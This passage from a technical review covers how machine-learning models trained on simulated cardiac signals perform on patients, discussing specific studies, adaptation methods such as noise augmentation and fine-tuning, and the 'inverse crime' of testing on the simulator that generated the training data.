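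Anatomy alone makes some left-sided sources hard to identify. Bocanegra-Pérez, Piella and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and interpretable prediction of the site of origin in outflow tract*, explain that beats from the aortic valve cusps, which belong to the left outflow tract, start close to the electrode of the first chest lead. They can therefore produce a pattern that doctors usually associate with the right side.

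### A less encouraging result at a third hospital

Bocanegra-Pérez's team, which included several of Doste's co-authors, tried the raw-signal approach on 114 patients from another hospital in Barcelona. They set aside a fifth of the patients, about 23 people, for testing. When they trained only on the rest, their most accurate models labelled every test patient as right-sided, which gave 68 percent ordinary accuracy but no correct left-sided cases.

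Bocanegra-Pérez and colleagues then added the simulated ECGs and the two earlier patient groups to the training data. The best model now recognised some left-sided sources, but its accuracy was 66 percent and its balanced accuracy only 54 percent. (The paper's discussion gives lower figures, 61 and 41 percent.) Both sets of figures are far below the 0.84 to 0.86 that Doste and colleagues reported. Bocanegra-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences in how they aligned the signals and how the hospitals recorded them. Their model also used all 12 leads instead of the most informative ones.

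This study didn't directly test transfer from simulation, because the training set included patients from the test hospital and the researchers didn't report a model trained on simulated signals alone. It does show that the earlier accuracy was not easy to reproduce, even with more data from real patients.

A model with much simpler inputs worked better. It used age, sex, high blood pressure, the transition lead (where the QRS complex changes from mostly downward to mostly upward) and the voltage in the third chest lead. It reached 89 percent accuracy and 86 percent balanced accuracy on the same hospital's patients, and adding the QRS model's prediction did not improve it further. When the researchers left out the transition lead, adding the QRS model's prediction helped about as much as putting that lead back, so the two probably carry much the same information. A simulated beat, however,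 has no age or sex unless the researchers build them into the cohort.

### Drivers of atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, electrical activity in the atria is fast and disorganised. Small regions called drivers can sustain it, either as waves that circle in place or as spots that fire rapidly. Many drivers lie near the pulmonary veins, which bring blood from the lungs into the left atrium. The standard ablation, pulmonary vein isolation, surrounds these veins with scar tissue so that electrical waves can't get out. It works less well when there are drivers elsewhere, so it would help to know before the procedure whether a patient has them.

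Luongo, Azzolin and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning enables noninvasive prediction of atrial fibrillation driver location and acute*, simulated drivers in two atrial models made from MRI scans of healthy people. They tried 300 positions and kept only drivers that lasted three seconds. This left 141 simulations, of which 10 had a driver near the pulmonary veins, 25 had one elsewhere in the left atrium and 106 had one in the right atrium. They calculated an ECG for each simulation on each of eight torso models, which gave 1,128 ECGs.

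The simulations had no ventricles, so the simulated ECGs contained only atrial waves. To make the clinical recordings comparable, the researchers removed the QRS complexes and T waves and bridged the gaps with smooth curves. They measured 103 features and used 11 to train a decision tree, another classifier that does not use deep learning. It classifies each ECG with a series of yes-or-no questions. Only 80 of the 1,128 ECGs came from drivers near the veins, so the researchers weighted the classes equally in training.

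The researchers tested the tree on 46 patients, whom they labeled by what happened during treatment. In 23 patients, pulmonary vein isolation ended the fibrillation or turned it into a more regular rhythm within a minute. The researchers labeled these patients as having drivers near the veins and the other 23 as having drivers elsewhere. Sensitivity is the share of the first group that the tree identified correctly, and specificity is the same share for the second group. The geometric mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity.

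| | Simulated test ECGs | Patients, first ECG | Patients, second ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 73.9% | 69.6% |
| Specificity | 76.3% | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Geometric mean | 85.3% | 78.1% | 71.7% |

On the first ECG, sensitivity was almost 22 points lower in patients than in simulation and specificity was 6 points higher, so their geometric mean fell by only 7 points. Each patient accounts for 4.3 points, so the loss in sensitivity corresponds to five people and the gain in specificity to between one and two.

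The second ECG was recorded from the same patients during the same procedure, also before the isolation. The tree's classification changed for three of the 46 patients, and Luongo and colleagues take this agreement of 93.5 percent as evidence that its classifications are not random. But the number of correct classifications fell from 36 to 33, so all three changes were from right to wrong. Using a different three seconds of recording nearly doubled the drop in accuracy from simulation to patients.

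The simulated sensitivity is also less certain than 1,128 ECGs would suggest, because it depends on only ten drivers near the veins. A random split of the ECGs can put the same driver in both the training and test sets, on different torsos, so the researchers repeated the test on anatomy left out of training. The geometric mean was 84.3 percent when they trained on one atrial model and tested on the other, and 85.3 percent when they held out each torso in turn. They had chosen the 11 features using both atrial models, so these tests weren't fully independent, but performance seems to have dropped very little on new anatomy.

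The choice of features probably helped. Luongo and colleagues avoided measurements from individual leads, which depend heavily on how the atria sit in the chest. Most of the 11 features describe how regular or variable the signal is over time. In the simulations, the veins and other obstacles held nearby drivers in place, so the rest of the atria received orderly waves. Drivers elsewhere could wander, and they produced more irregular ECGs. A simulator can reproduce this difference without getting the exact shape of each wave right.

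Some apparent errors in patients may be errors in the labels, because nobody measured where the drivers were. The simulations partly support the labelling rule, since virtual isolation ended or reorganised the fibrillation in all ten cases with drivers near the veins and in only three of the other 131. But the simulations contained only stable drivers, while a patient's fibrillation may also depend on waves that wander or collide. Isolation can also fail in a patient for reasons unrelated to the driver's location.

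A doctor planning treatment may find it more useful to predict whether the isolation will work than where the driver is. Of the 21 patients whom the tree placed in the pulmonary-vein group, the procedure worked at once in 17, or 81 percent. That percentage applies only where about half of all patients respond, as in this test. The fibrillation can also return after stopping during the procedure, and Luongo and colleagues call for a follow-up study of recurrence.

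The group later worked on atrial flutter, a more regular rhythm in which a wave circles around a fixed path. In *Hybrid machine learning to localize atrial flutter substrates using the surface 12-lead*, Luongo, Vacanti and colleagues trained a classifier on both simulated and clinical ECGs to distinguish three types of path. It classified 76.3 percent of 114 ECGs from 38 patients correctly. Sensitivity was 90 percent for the common path through a strip of muscle in the right atrium, 75 percent for paths around the mitral valve and 64 percent for other paths in the left atrium. This is well above chance for three classes, but we can't tell how much the simulations contributed because the classifier was also trained on clinical ECGs.

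### What models lose between hospitals

A model trained entirely on real ECGs also tends to lose accuracy at a new hospital, and that loss is the right baseline for judging a model trained on simulations. Researchers often measure it as a drop in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

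Wang and Lu (2026), in *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification*, write that ECG models with an AUROC well above 0.90 routinely lose 0.10 to 0.20 on data from elsewhere. They give no source for this range, but the loss in their own experiment was at its lower end. They trained a small neural network on German ECGs from PTB-XL and tested it, without further training, on a Chinese collection. The average AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.754 for the four diagnoses they could compare. On an American collection it was 0.642, but those ECGs came from only 48 long recordings with two leads each, so the equipment differed as well as the patients.

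The real populations differed considerably. For example, the average heart rate was 80 beats per minute in the German recordings and 114 in the Chinese ones. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, which covers evidence up to May 2026, describes a similar pattern across studies of arrhythmia detection. Accuracy was often nearly perfect on carefully selected public data but lower in larger clinical groups or external tests.

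An AUROC can't be compared directly with the accuracies that Doste and Luongo report, but it can be roughly converted. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, when the AUROC falls from 0.859 to 0.754, the best achievable balanced accuracy falls from about 0.78 to 0.69. That loss of 9 points is close to the 10 to 12 points that Doste and colleagues' main classifiers lost on the Ningbo patients, and within the range of 7 to 14 points lost in the atrial fibrillation study.

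The table from Doste and colleagues allows a more direct comparison on the same 31 patients. With the full feature set, the classifier trained on real ECGs from Ningbo fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.76 in Barcelona, a drop of 0.16, while the simulation-trained classifier dropped by 0.13. With raw signals, the drops were 0.31 and 0.25, respectively. In this small group, performance fell no more between simulation and patients than between one hospital and another. This result is encouraging for decisions between two broad regions, but it doesn't extend to locating a source in millimetres, where models trained on real recordings did far better than Pilia and colleagues' networks.

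### A deep network without a patient test

Deep learning can sort simulated ECGs into much finer regions. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate the extra connection between atria and ventricles that causes Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. This connection bypasses the atrioventricular node, so part of the ventricular muscle activates too early and the start of the QRS complex changes shape. Doctors can cure the condition by ablating the connection, but they need to know where it is.

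The researchers used 8,842 simulated ECGs, each with a connection at a different place in the digital twin of one healthy person. They divided the ventricles into 24 regions, whereas the largest patient study they cite had 645 patients and only three regions. Their best network assigned 95.5 percent of the test ECGs to the correct region. A second version, which treats the 12 leads as the columns of an image, reached 95.0 percent.

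All the test ECGs came from the same twin as the training ECGs. With so many connections simulated in a single heart, most test cases probably had a close neighbour in the training set. The errors fit this explanation, since most were near the border between regions. In 39 of its 44 errors, the image-based network ranked the correct region second. These results show that the network can interpolate between known sites in one heart, but the researchers did not test it on another heart or on any patient, so its sim-to-real gap is unknown.

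Ragonesi and colleagues also compared the image-based network with two sets of rules that doctors use to locate these connections. On simulated ECGs regrouped to match the rules' regions, the network was correct every time, while the rules were correct 76 and 72 percent of the time. But the network had trained on ECGs from the same simulated heart, while the rules were designed for patients in general. Some of the rules' errors may reflect differences between the simulated heart and real ones. A fair comparison would require patients whose connection had been located during ablation.

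The researchers calculated which parts of each ECG most influenced the network's answer. The early part of the QRS complex stood out, as expected from the physiology, and V2 was the most important lead. Doste and colleagues had also found V2 the most useful for outflow-tract beats, using 16 hearts and real patients. Ragonesi and colleagues still warn that V2's importance here may partly come from the position of this one person's heart and electrodes. The warning is reasonable because moving the electrodes sharply increased the error of Monaci and colleagues' network, which had also trained on a single torso.

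## Adapting the model to real recordings

Researchers did not adjust most of the simulation-trained models described so far before applying them to patients. Exceptions include Pilia and colleagues' filter for details found only in simulation. Adaptation methods differ mainly in what patient data they need. Some need none, some need recordings without a diagnosis, and the most demanding need recordings for which the right answer is known.

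### Adding noise and variation

The simplest method is to make the simulated signals as noisy as real ones. Sánchez, Luongo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Characterize Atrial Fibrotic Substrate From Intracardiac Signals*, did this for electrograms that a catheter records inside the atria. From four patients' recordings they cut 13 segments that contained no heartbeat, and fitted an autoregressive model to them:

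$$X_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \varphi_i X_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each noise value $X_t$ is a weighted sum of the $p$ values before it plus a random number $\varepsilon_t$. Once the weights $\varphi_i$ are fixed, the formula can produce any amount of new noise that fluctuates like the noise in the hospital's recordings, without any labeling.

The noise changed some of the features that the researchers planned to use much more than others. In healthy tissue, Shannon entropy, a measure of how irregular a signal is, rose from 0.57 to 3.33, while sample entropy, another measure of irregularity, rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. A classifier that had learned from clean simulations to rely on Shannon entropy would probably misclassify most real recordings, so adding noise also helps in choosing features. However, it can't correct errors in the underlying simulated signal. The simulated electrograms of healthy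 tissue were still too large (2.25 mV on average, compared with 1.67 mV in patients), partly because the virtual catheter always had perfect contact with the tissue.

Domain randomisation makes synthetic signals vary more widely than real ones. Kaisti, Laitala and Wong (2023), in *Domain randomization using synthetic electrocardiograms for training neural networks*, trained networks to find R waves in recordings from a wearable single-lead monitor. They varied the waveform shape, the time between beats and the noise for every training example. They then tested the networks on real recordings made during physical activity and in atrial fibrillation. Once the variation exceeded that in real data, the networks performed as well as or better than networks trained on real ECGs.

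Randomisation suits this task because the R wave stays at a known point in the beat however much the beat's shape changes. Finding where in the heart a beat starts is different, because the location has to be inferred from that shape. Pilia and colleagues also varied heart shape and conduction speed widely, but their networks were still off by more than 30 mm in patients. Randomisation only protects against differences that the simulations include, and theirs used one torso and no scars. Adding variation can also create ambiguity. If two starting points produce the same ECG in two different torsos, a network trained on both torsos can't tell the starting points apart unless it also receives information about the torso.

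### Learning the difference between simulated and real signals

Unlabelled clinical recordings can do more than supply noise. A network first condenses a signal into a set of numbers, $h$, and then calculates its answer from them. Researchers can train it so that these numbers look alike for simulated signals $s$ and real signals $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2\big(h(s),\, h(x)\big)$$

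The first term is the ordinary error on labelled simulated signals. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic used to compare whole waveforms, calculated here on the condensed signals. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Adversarial versions replace the second term with a classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated signals, and train the network to make the classifier fail.

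These methods can fail badly when the two sets contain different proportions of disease. Suppose half of the simulated ECGs show an infarct, but only 5 percent of the hospital's do. If the network is accurate on simulated signals and the match is perfect, it will diagnose an infarct in half of the hospital's patients. The training loss would still be very low, and without labels nobody would notice the error. Giving the simulated set roughly the hospital's proportions of disease prevents the worst errors, but it requires knowing those proportions.

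A few labelled recordings let researchers measure the difference between simulated and real ECGs directly. Alawad and Wang tried this in 2019 to locate where a heartbeat starts. They simulated ECGs on each patient's own anatomy and combined them with ECGs recorded while a cardiologist paced that patient's heart from known sites. The simulation error varies from site to site, and their method estimates and accounts for this variation. Each newly paced site adds a labelled example. According to Pilia and colleagues, the location errors were still about 30 mm. The labels also come from a catheter already inside the heart, so the method could guide a procedure in progress but not help a doctor plan one beforehand.

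### Training on simulated and real signals together

For some tasks, patient data can provide labels for only one of the classes. Sánchez and colleagues wanted to estimate the density and depth of fibrosis under a catheter. Clinical electrograms don't include that information, but a doctor can mark strong signals (above 0.5 mV) as coming from healthy tissue. The researchers therefore combined 1,198 healthy signals from four patients with 1,140 simulated ones. The simulations covered a patch of atrial tissue 30 mm square and 2 mm thick, either healthy or containing collagen at four densities and three depths.

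The researchers trained decision trees on features such as amplitude and entropy. Over 100 random splits of the data, the tree that separated fibrotic from healthy tissue was right 98.0 percent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, because every clinical signal in the set was labelled healthy and every fibrotic signal was simulated. A tree that had only learned to tell real recordings from simulated ones would have classified all the clinical signals correctly. The random splits also put signals from the same four patients in both the training and the test data.

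The researchers then applied the trees to five other patients. If the trees had only learned to recognise real recordings, they would have classified all of these patients' tissue as healthy. They marked some of it as fibrotic, so they must have learned something about fibrosis or low amplitude. The areas they marked overlapped moderately with the areas of low voltage. The average Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, was 0.70, and in one patient it was 0.59. But the researchers hope to replace low voltage as the criterion for fibrosis, so where the two maps differ, the trees may be wrong or may be more accurate. Telling which would require an independent measurement of fibrosis, such as contrast-enhanced MRI.

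The paper also concludes that mixed data characterise tissue better than simulated data alone, but it reports no results for a tree trained only on simulated signals. Doste and colleagues made that comparison for outflow-tract beats and found that adding real ECGs to the simulated ones never helped.

A model can lose much of its accuracy when a setting that was fixed in all its training simulations changes. Sánchez and colleagues trained their model only on simulations in which the catheter touched the tissue. When they simulated a gap of 1.1 mm, accuracy fell from 97 to 59 percent for the density of fibrosis and from 95 to 33 percent for its depth, the latter not much better than guessing among four classes. Catheters often lose contact in a beating heart, and the researchers suggest adding signals recorded at a distance from the tissue to the training set.

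### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Instead of mixing the two kinds of data, researchers can use them one after the other. They pre-train a network on artificial signals and then fine-tune it, meaning that they continue the training on a smaller set of labelled clinical recordings. Nonaka and Seita (2026), in *Boosting ECG Classification Performance by Pre-training with Synthesized Data*, tested this with ten kinds of neural network. Their artificial ECGs don't come from a heart model. Each beat is a sum of five bell-shaped bumps, one for each wave:

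$$x(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\, e^{-(t-c_k)^2/(2b_k^2)}$$

The height $A_k$, position $c_k$ and width $b_k$ of each bump vary at random around values the researchers chose by hand. They wrote a rule for each disease. The rule for atrial fibrillation, for example, removes the P wave, adds a ripple to the baseline and shortens the time between beats.

Each network had to distinguish ECGs with one abnormality from normal ECGs in PTB-XL. The table gives the average F1 score over the ten networks. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and is low if either is low.

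| Abnormality | Real cases in training | Real only | Artificial only | Artificial, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial flutter | 35 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome | 44 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Extra ventricular beats | 659 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 968 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

Networks trained only on the artificial ECGs were nearly useless for the two rare conditions. But pre-training on the same ECGs, followed by training on real ones, helped with three of the four abnormalities, and helped most when there were few real cases. Nonaka and Seita confirmed this pattern by removing real cases from the training set, down to a single one. The relative gain from pre-training grew as they removed more cases.

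The gain for atrial flutter is probably smaller than it looks. The test set had flutter ECGs from only 12 patients, among more than 1,400 normal ECGs. The F1 score also depends on the threshold at which a network's output counts as a detection, which the researchers fixed at 0.5. Pre-training improved the F1 score for flutter by 33 percent, but it improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, by only 4 percent. So the networks trained only on real ECGs could already rank the flutter cases quite well, and a badly placed threshold may explain much of their low F1 scores. Moving the threshold is much easier than writing a simulator. The choice of network mattered too. The best one scored 0.90 for flutter without pre-training, above the average of 0.85 with it.

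A formula like this can only imitate features that someone can describe with a rule. It doesn't model the heart, so it can't label an ECG with the position of a scar or the starting point of a beat. Pre-training for tasks that use those labels needs signals from a physical model.

### A worked example with pressure waves

*Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers* combines several of these methods. Instead of ECGs, it uses two pulse-wave signals, the pressure in the artery at the wrist and the photoplethysmogram (PPG), which a light sensor on the finger records. From eight seconds of either signal, the network estimates heart rate, cardiac output (how much blood the heart pumps per minute), systemic vascular resistance (how strongly the blood vessels oppose the flow) and ejection time.

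The simulator calculates blood flow through the 116 largest arteries, treating each as a tapering elastic tube. The researchers generated 80,000 virtual people aged 25 to 75, varying their height, heart rate, arteries and other properties. They discarded everyone with unrealistic blood pressure, which left 32,246, and trained the model on 70 percent of these (about 22,600).

#### A network that returns a distribution

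The method is neural posterior estimation, the approach from the example of the thrown ball. To produce the probability distribution, a first network condenses the 1,000 samples of a waveform into 90 numbers and adds the person's age. Call the result $h$. A second part, a normalising flow, uses $h$ to convert a standard bell curve into the distribution for this patient. For a single quantity $\theta$ and a single step, the conversion is

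$$z = e^{a(h)}\,\theta + b(h)$$

where $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution of $\theta$ is then a bell curve with its centre at $-b\,e^{-a}$ and a standard deviation of $e^{-a}$. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ so that the true values of the virtual people get high probability. A clear waveform should produce a large $a$ and a narrow distribution, and an ambiguous one a small $a$ and a wide distribution. The real network chains three such steps, in which the $a$ and $b$ for one quantity also depend on the others. It can therefore represent the fact that, for instance, a high cardiac output is plausible only together with a low resistance.

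The network doesn't estimate the lengths and widths of the arteries, but they vary between virtual people. The distribution therefore includes the uncertainty from not knowing the dimensions of a patient's arteries.

#### How much noise to train with

The researchers trained three versions of the model on pressure waves: one on clean signals, one on signals with a fixed high level of noise, and one on signals with randomly varying noise levels. The version trained on clean signals failed on noisy ones, and the version trained on high noise was less accurate on clean signals than it could have been. The version trained on varying noise did reasonably well throughout, and its uncertainty estimates were about right at nearly all noise levels, so the researchers used it for everything else.

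All the test signals in this comparison were simulated, and the best noise level for real patients can be different. In an earlier study from the same group, Wehenkel and colleagues found that in simulation, less noise narrowed the range of plausible ejection times, as expected, but the networks trained with high noise did best on intensive-care patients.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two features of the waveform indicate the ejection time. The coarse one has a random error of 20 ms. The fine one has a random error of 5 ms in simulation, but its estimate is always 50 ms too high in patients because of an error in the simulator. A network trained on clean simulations weights each feature by its precision, so the fine feature gets 94 percent of the weight. The network's typical error is then 5 ms in simulation and 47 ms in patients. Adding noise with a standard deviation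 of 40 ms to the fine feature during training lowers its weight to 20 percent. The network's typical error rises to 16 ms on clean simulated signals but falls to 19 ms in patients.

Training with noise makes a network rely less on fine detail, which helps if the simulator gets that detail wrong. As Wehenkel and colleagues point out, it also leaves fewer features to learn from. In the later study, the researchers also varied the simulator itself. It calculates ejection time from heart rate and the volume of each beat with a fixed formula, so they added a random shift of up to 40 ms and slightly varied the coefficients. They did not check the result on patients' ejection times.

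#### Results in surgical patients

The researchers tested the network, which had trained only on simulated people, on 10,348 eight-second segments recorded from 49 patients during non-cardiac surgery. It estimated heart rate accurately. For cardiac output, the rank correlation between estimated and measured values over time was above 0.7 within most patients. Its resistance estimates followed the measurements less closely. The PPG gave worse results than the pressure wave, probably because the simulator converts pressure into a PPG too crudely.

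A rank correlation only measures whether the estimate rises and falls at the right moments. A network that always overestimated cardiac output by 2 litres per minute could still score a perfect 1. Such a network could show an anaesthetist that a patient's output is dropping, but not whether it is dangerously low. The paper is inconsistent about absolute values. Its results section describes the relative error for cardiac output as in line with current monitors, for which the usual limit is 30 percent, but its discussion says the network could not predict absolute values.

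The reference values for resistance came from a commercial monitor, the EV1000, whose accuracy other researchers have questioned. The monitor uses pulse-wave analysis, so like the network, it works from a pressure wave. If the cardiac-output values came from the same monitor, the network and its reference may share some errors, which would inflate the agreement between them. The filtering may also have made resistance harder to estimate, because it removes everything slower than 0.5 Hz, including the average pressure, which doctors use to calculate resistance. The network has to estimate resistance from the shape of the wave instead.

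#### Rejecting uncertain cases

Leaving out this network's uncertain predictions reduced the average error, and the error fell further as the researchers lowered the limit on the standard deviation.

Which patients lose their estimate matters as much as the improvement. The researchers suspect that some of the uncertain waveforms come from diseases such as aortic regurgitation, a leak in the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and others from noise unlike any in the simulation. If a sensor is loose, it can be reattached and the measurement repeated, but a patient with a leaking valve would be rejected every time. The average error of the accepted cases would therefore not measure how well the model works for such patients.

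#### Fine-tuning on a few patients

The researchers fine-tuned the model with labelled recordings from up to 148 other patients in the same database, giving real and simulated examples equal weight in the loss. They retrained only the part that condenses the waveform and kept the normalising flow fixed. This assumes that the simulator is right about how cardiac output, resistance and heart rate relate to one another, and wrong mainly about what the waves look like. Retraining fewer parts also makes it harder for the network to memorise a small number of patients.

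They compared three networks as the number of real patients grew: one trained only on simulated data, one trained only on real patients, and the fine-tuned one. The simulation-only network often followed changes over time better than the patient-only network, but its absolute values were less accurate, especially for resistance and with the PPG. The fine-tuned network needed only a few patients to outperform both on correlation and error. It seems to have learned from simulation which way the waveform changes when cardiac output changes, and then corrected its absolute values by training on patients.

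The fine-tuning and test patients came from the same database, so the network may have partly adapted to that database's monitors. A hospital with other equipment might need labelled data from a few of its own patients.

### Hybrid twins

All these methods change the network or its training data, but not the simulator's equations. A hybrid twin does change the equations, keeping the physics that researchers trust and using a neural network to learn the rest from recordings.

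Vadhavkar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HAPI-EP*, built such a twin for the electrical wave in the ventricles. They started from the monodomain model, kept a simple set of equations for the cell's own currents, and replaced the term for current from neighbouring tissue with a small network:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = f_{\text{network}}(u;\, z_1) + f_{\text{cell}}(u, v;\, z_2) + \text{stimulus}$$

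Here $u$ is the voltage, $v$ describes how far the cell has recovered, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are settings for a particular heart. The network models how the wave spreads because conductivity and fibre direction are hard to measure in a living person.

The danger is that a flexible correction can compensate for a wrong value elsewhere. The twin then reproduces the beat that it was fitted to, but with the wrong cell properties, and it fails on the next beat. Vadhavkar and colleagues therefore trained their system to predict instead of to reproduce. It receives a few beats from a heart, estimates $z_1$ and $z_2$, and has to predict a different beat that starts somewhere else. In tests on simulated hearts, an otherwise similar hybrid trained to reproduce its input had an average error in repolarisation time of 3.6 for the beat it had seen and 5.3 for a new one. For HAPI-EP, the errors were 2.1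 and 2.2. (The paper gives no unit for these times, but it is presumably milliseconds.)

The test on real data used recordings from dogs, not patients. A sock of electrodes around the heart measured the signals while the researchers paced the left ventricle from four sites. They adapted each twin to the recordings from three sites, predicted those from the fourth, and repeated this for each site in turn. The networks that estimate a heart's settings had trained on simulated human hearts.

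| Twin | How it adapts | Activation time error | Repolarisation time error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | Search for each heart | 10.2 | 12.2 | 27 min |
| Physics only | Trained network | 6.6 | 16.1 | 30 s |
| Hybrid | Search for each heart | 9.6 | 9.3 | 55 min |
| Hybrid | Network trained to reproduce | 6.7 | 15.6 | 28 s |
| Hybrid (HAPI-EP) | Network trained to predict | 5.1 | 11.4 | 32 s |

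In simulation, the physics-only twin with a trained network had predicted activation better than HAPI-EP, as expected, because its equations had generated the data. On the dog recordings, it did worse than HAPI-EP, and both physics-only twins clearly overestimated repolarisation times, which illustrates the effect of misspecification. Adding a learned correction wasn't enough to fix this, as the hybrid trained to reproduce its input did almost as badly on repolarisation. The hybrid fitted by a slow search predicted repolarisation best, but with only four test beats, its lead over HAPI-EP could easily be due to chance.

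This is early evidence. The researchers knew where each beat started, which a doctor looking for the source of an arrhythmia doesn't know. The twins also have the same cell and conduction properties throughout the heart, so they can't yet represent a scar. If hybrid twins eventually work in patients, they could also produce more realistic training signals for diagnostic networks. The learned part would need to be tested in the diseases of interest, because a correction learned from healthy muscle may be wrong in damaged muscle.

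### Twins of single cells

Single heart cells are a simpler case because researchers can measure much more of what the simulator predicts. In *Large-scale synthetic data enable digital twins of human excitable cells*, Yang, Jeng and colleagues (2026) used a voltage clamp on heart muscle cells grown from human stem cells. The clamp holds the voltage across a cell's membrane at chosen levels and measures the current that flows. A network uses one such recording to estimate 52 cell-model parameters, which describe six ion currents.

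The researchers also used simulation to design the experiment. They tested voltage steps on 200,000 simulated cells at a time, trained a network on the resulting currents and kept the step that allowed the most accurate estimates. They then chose the next step the same way.

The cell model describes cells at body temperature, but the laboratory recorded at room temperature, where ion channels open and close more slowly. The researchers had to correct for this difference before using the network on living cells. They assumed that channel speed changes threefold for every 10 °C, which makes the channels about 3.7 times slower at 25 °C than at 37 °C. They call this a coarse first approximation because it treats all channels alike. They then trained the network on 1.1 million simulated cells, varying each parameter by up to 40 percent in either direction.

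For each of two living cells, the researchers put the estimated parameters into the cell model and simulated an action potential, which closely matched the measured one. This is a meaningful test because the network had received only the clamp currents, not the action potentials. But the test covered only two cells from one cell line, and the paper shows the agreement as overlaid curves instead of reporting a numerical error.

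Matching the action potential also doesn't confirm each of the 52 parameters, since a current that is too strong can make up for another that is too weak. Drugs could provide a sharper test. When Yang and colleagues simulated a drug that blocks one of the potassium currents, one twin developed abnormal extra rises in voltage and the other stayed stable. Giving the drug to the same two living cells would show whether the twins had the right currents or only matched the action potential. The journal eLife, in its published assessment of the paper, rated the evidence convincing overall but advised that the claims should better reflect the level of validation so far.

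### Choosing a method

The choice of adaptation method depends first on whether anyone can measure the right answer in patients. The density of fibrosis under a catheter is hard to measure, so fine-tuning isn't an option. The remaining methods are adding noise, randomising the simulations and using unlabelled recordings, and it will be hard to find out whether they worked. For cardiac output, or the site of a paced beat, labels are hard to get but obtainable. It then makes sense to set some labelled patients aside for testing before trying any adaptation, because several of these methods can improve results in simulation while making them worse in patients, or the reverse.

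Adding realistic noise takes almost no effort and is worth doing at several strengths in nearly every case. Randomisation is a good choice when the variation doesn't change the correct answer, as in detecting R waves, but it is riskier when the answer depends on small differences in shape. Matching simulated signals to unlabelled real ones requires a similar mix of diseases in both sets.

When labels are available from a few dozen patients, fine-tuning is best supported by the evidence, from both the pressure waves and the rare arrhythmias. If the estimates follow a patient's changes well but are consistently too high or too low, a simpler correction may be enough, such as using one reference measurement at the start of an operation to set the level for that patient. When many hundreds of labelled cases are available, a network trained on real recordings alone is the first thing to try. Nonaka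 and Seita's pre-training made the average result slightly worse for atrial fibrillation, which had 968 real cases.

Adding simulated examples does not correct errors in the simulator, though it is often the easiest change to make. Yang and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 200,000 simulated cells halved the typical error in the estimated parameters, from 0.041 to 0.020, when they tested on other simulated cells. More examples bring a network closer to the exact inverse of its simulator, and if the simulator is wrong, that inverse is wrong too. In the invented example with ejection time, the fine feature gets 94 percent of the weight because that is the correct weight in the simulation. Adding a million virtual people would change neither that weight nor the 47 ms error in patients.

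Wehenkel and colleagues separate two kinds of misspecification. In the first, the simulated population is wrong. Their virtual people were healthy, while their real patients were in intensive care. Simulating sicker people, rather than more healthy ones, can fix this. In the second, the simulator turns the right parameters into the wrong signal. Fixing this requires changing the equations, hiding the faulty detail with noise or correcting the network with real recordings. Pilia and colleagues' 1.8 million simulated signals probably suffered from both kinds. The simulated hearts had no scars and the simulated torso had no lungs, and generating more signals with the same simulator would not have added them.

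## Why reported accuracy can be too high, and how to correct it

If a simulator leaves out scars or lungs, its test signals won't show their effects, so a model can do very well on a simulated test and badly in patients. Testing on patients avoids this problem, but the reported accuracy can still be unreliable if there are too few patients, if they are unusually easy to diagnose, or if the researchers chose the final model after seeing how it did on them.

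### Testing on the simulator that made the training data

Testing a method on data from the same model that the method relies on is known as an inverse crime. Colton and Kress coined the term in a textbook on wave scattering. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, works through a simple case that shows how much such a test can hide. Suppose a measurement $d$ depends on an unknown quantity $\varphi$ through $d = a_1\varphi + a_2\varphi^2$, but the method leaves out the second term and looks for the value $\varepsilon$ that satisfies $d = a_1\varepsilon$. Its answer is

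$$\varepsilon = \varphi + \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,\varphi^2$$

If $a_2/a_1$ is 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, the estimate is 0.48, which is 20 percent too high. If researchers also left out the second term when they generated their test data, they would measure zero error.

*Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) argues against using the term for methods that learn from examples, because they never use the simulator's equations and, in practice, the same device might supply both the training examples and the new measurements. This argument is reasonable for a scanner whose own recordings serve as training data, but it doesn't apply when the training signals come from a simulator and the new ones from a patient. Whether or not the term is used, a test on the same simulator leaves out every difference between the simulator and the patient.

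PAA-Net, Wang and colleagues' infarct-mapping network, shows how large the effect can be. Its input is eight ECG leads and the shape of a heart, given as 4,096 points. It labels each point as normal, scar or border zone (the damaged but living tissue around a scar). The paper's abstract reports a Dice overlap of 0.74 for scar and 0.55 for the border zone, both measured on simulated infarcts.

The researchers divided their data by patient, so the test hearts were new to the network. But they drew the scars in all the hearts with the same rule:

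$$\text{scar} = \{x : N(x) > \tau + \lambda\,(1 - T(x))\}$$

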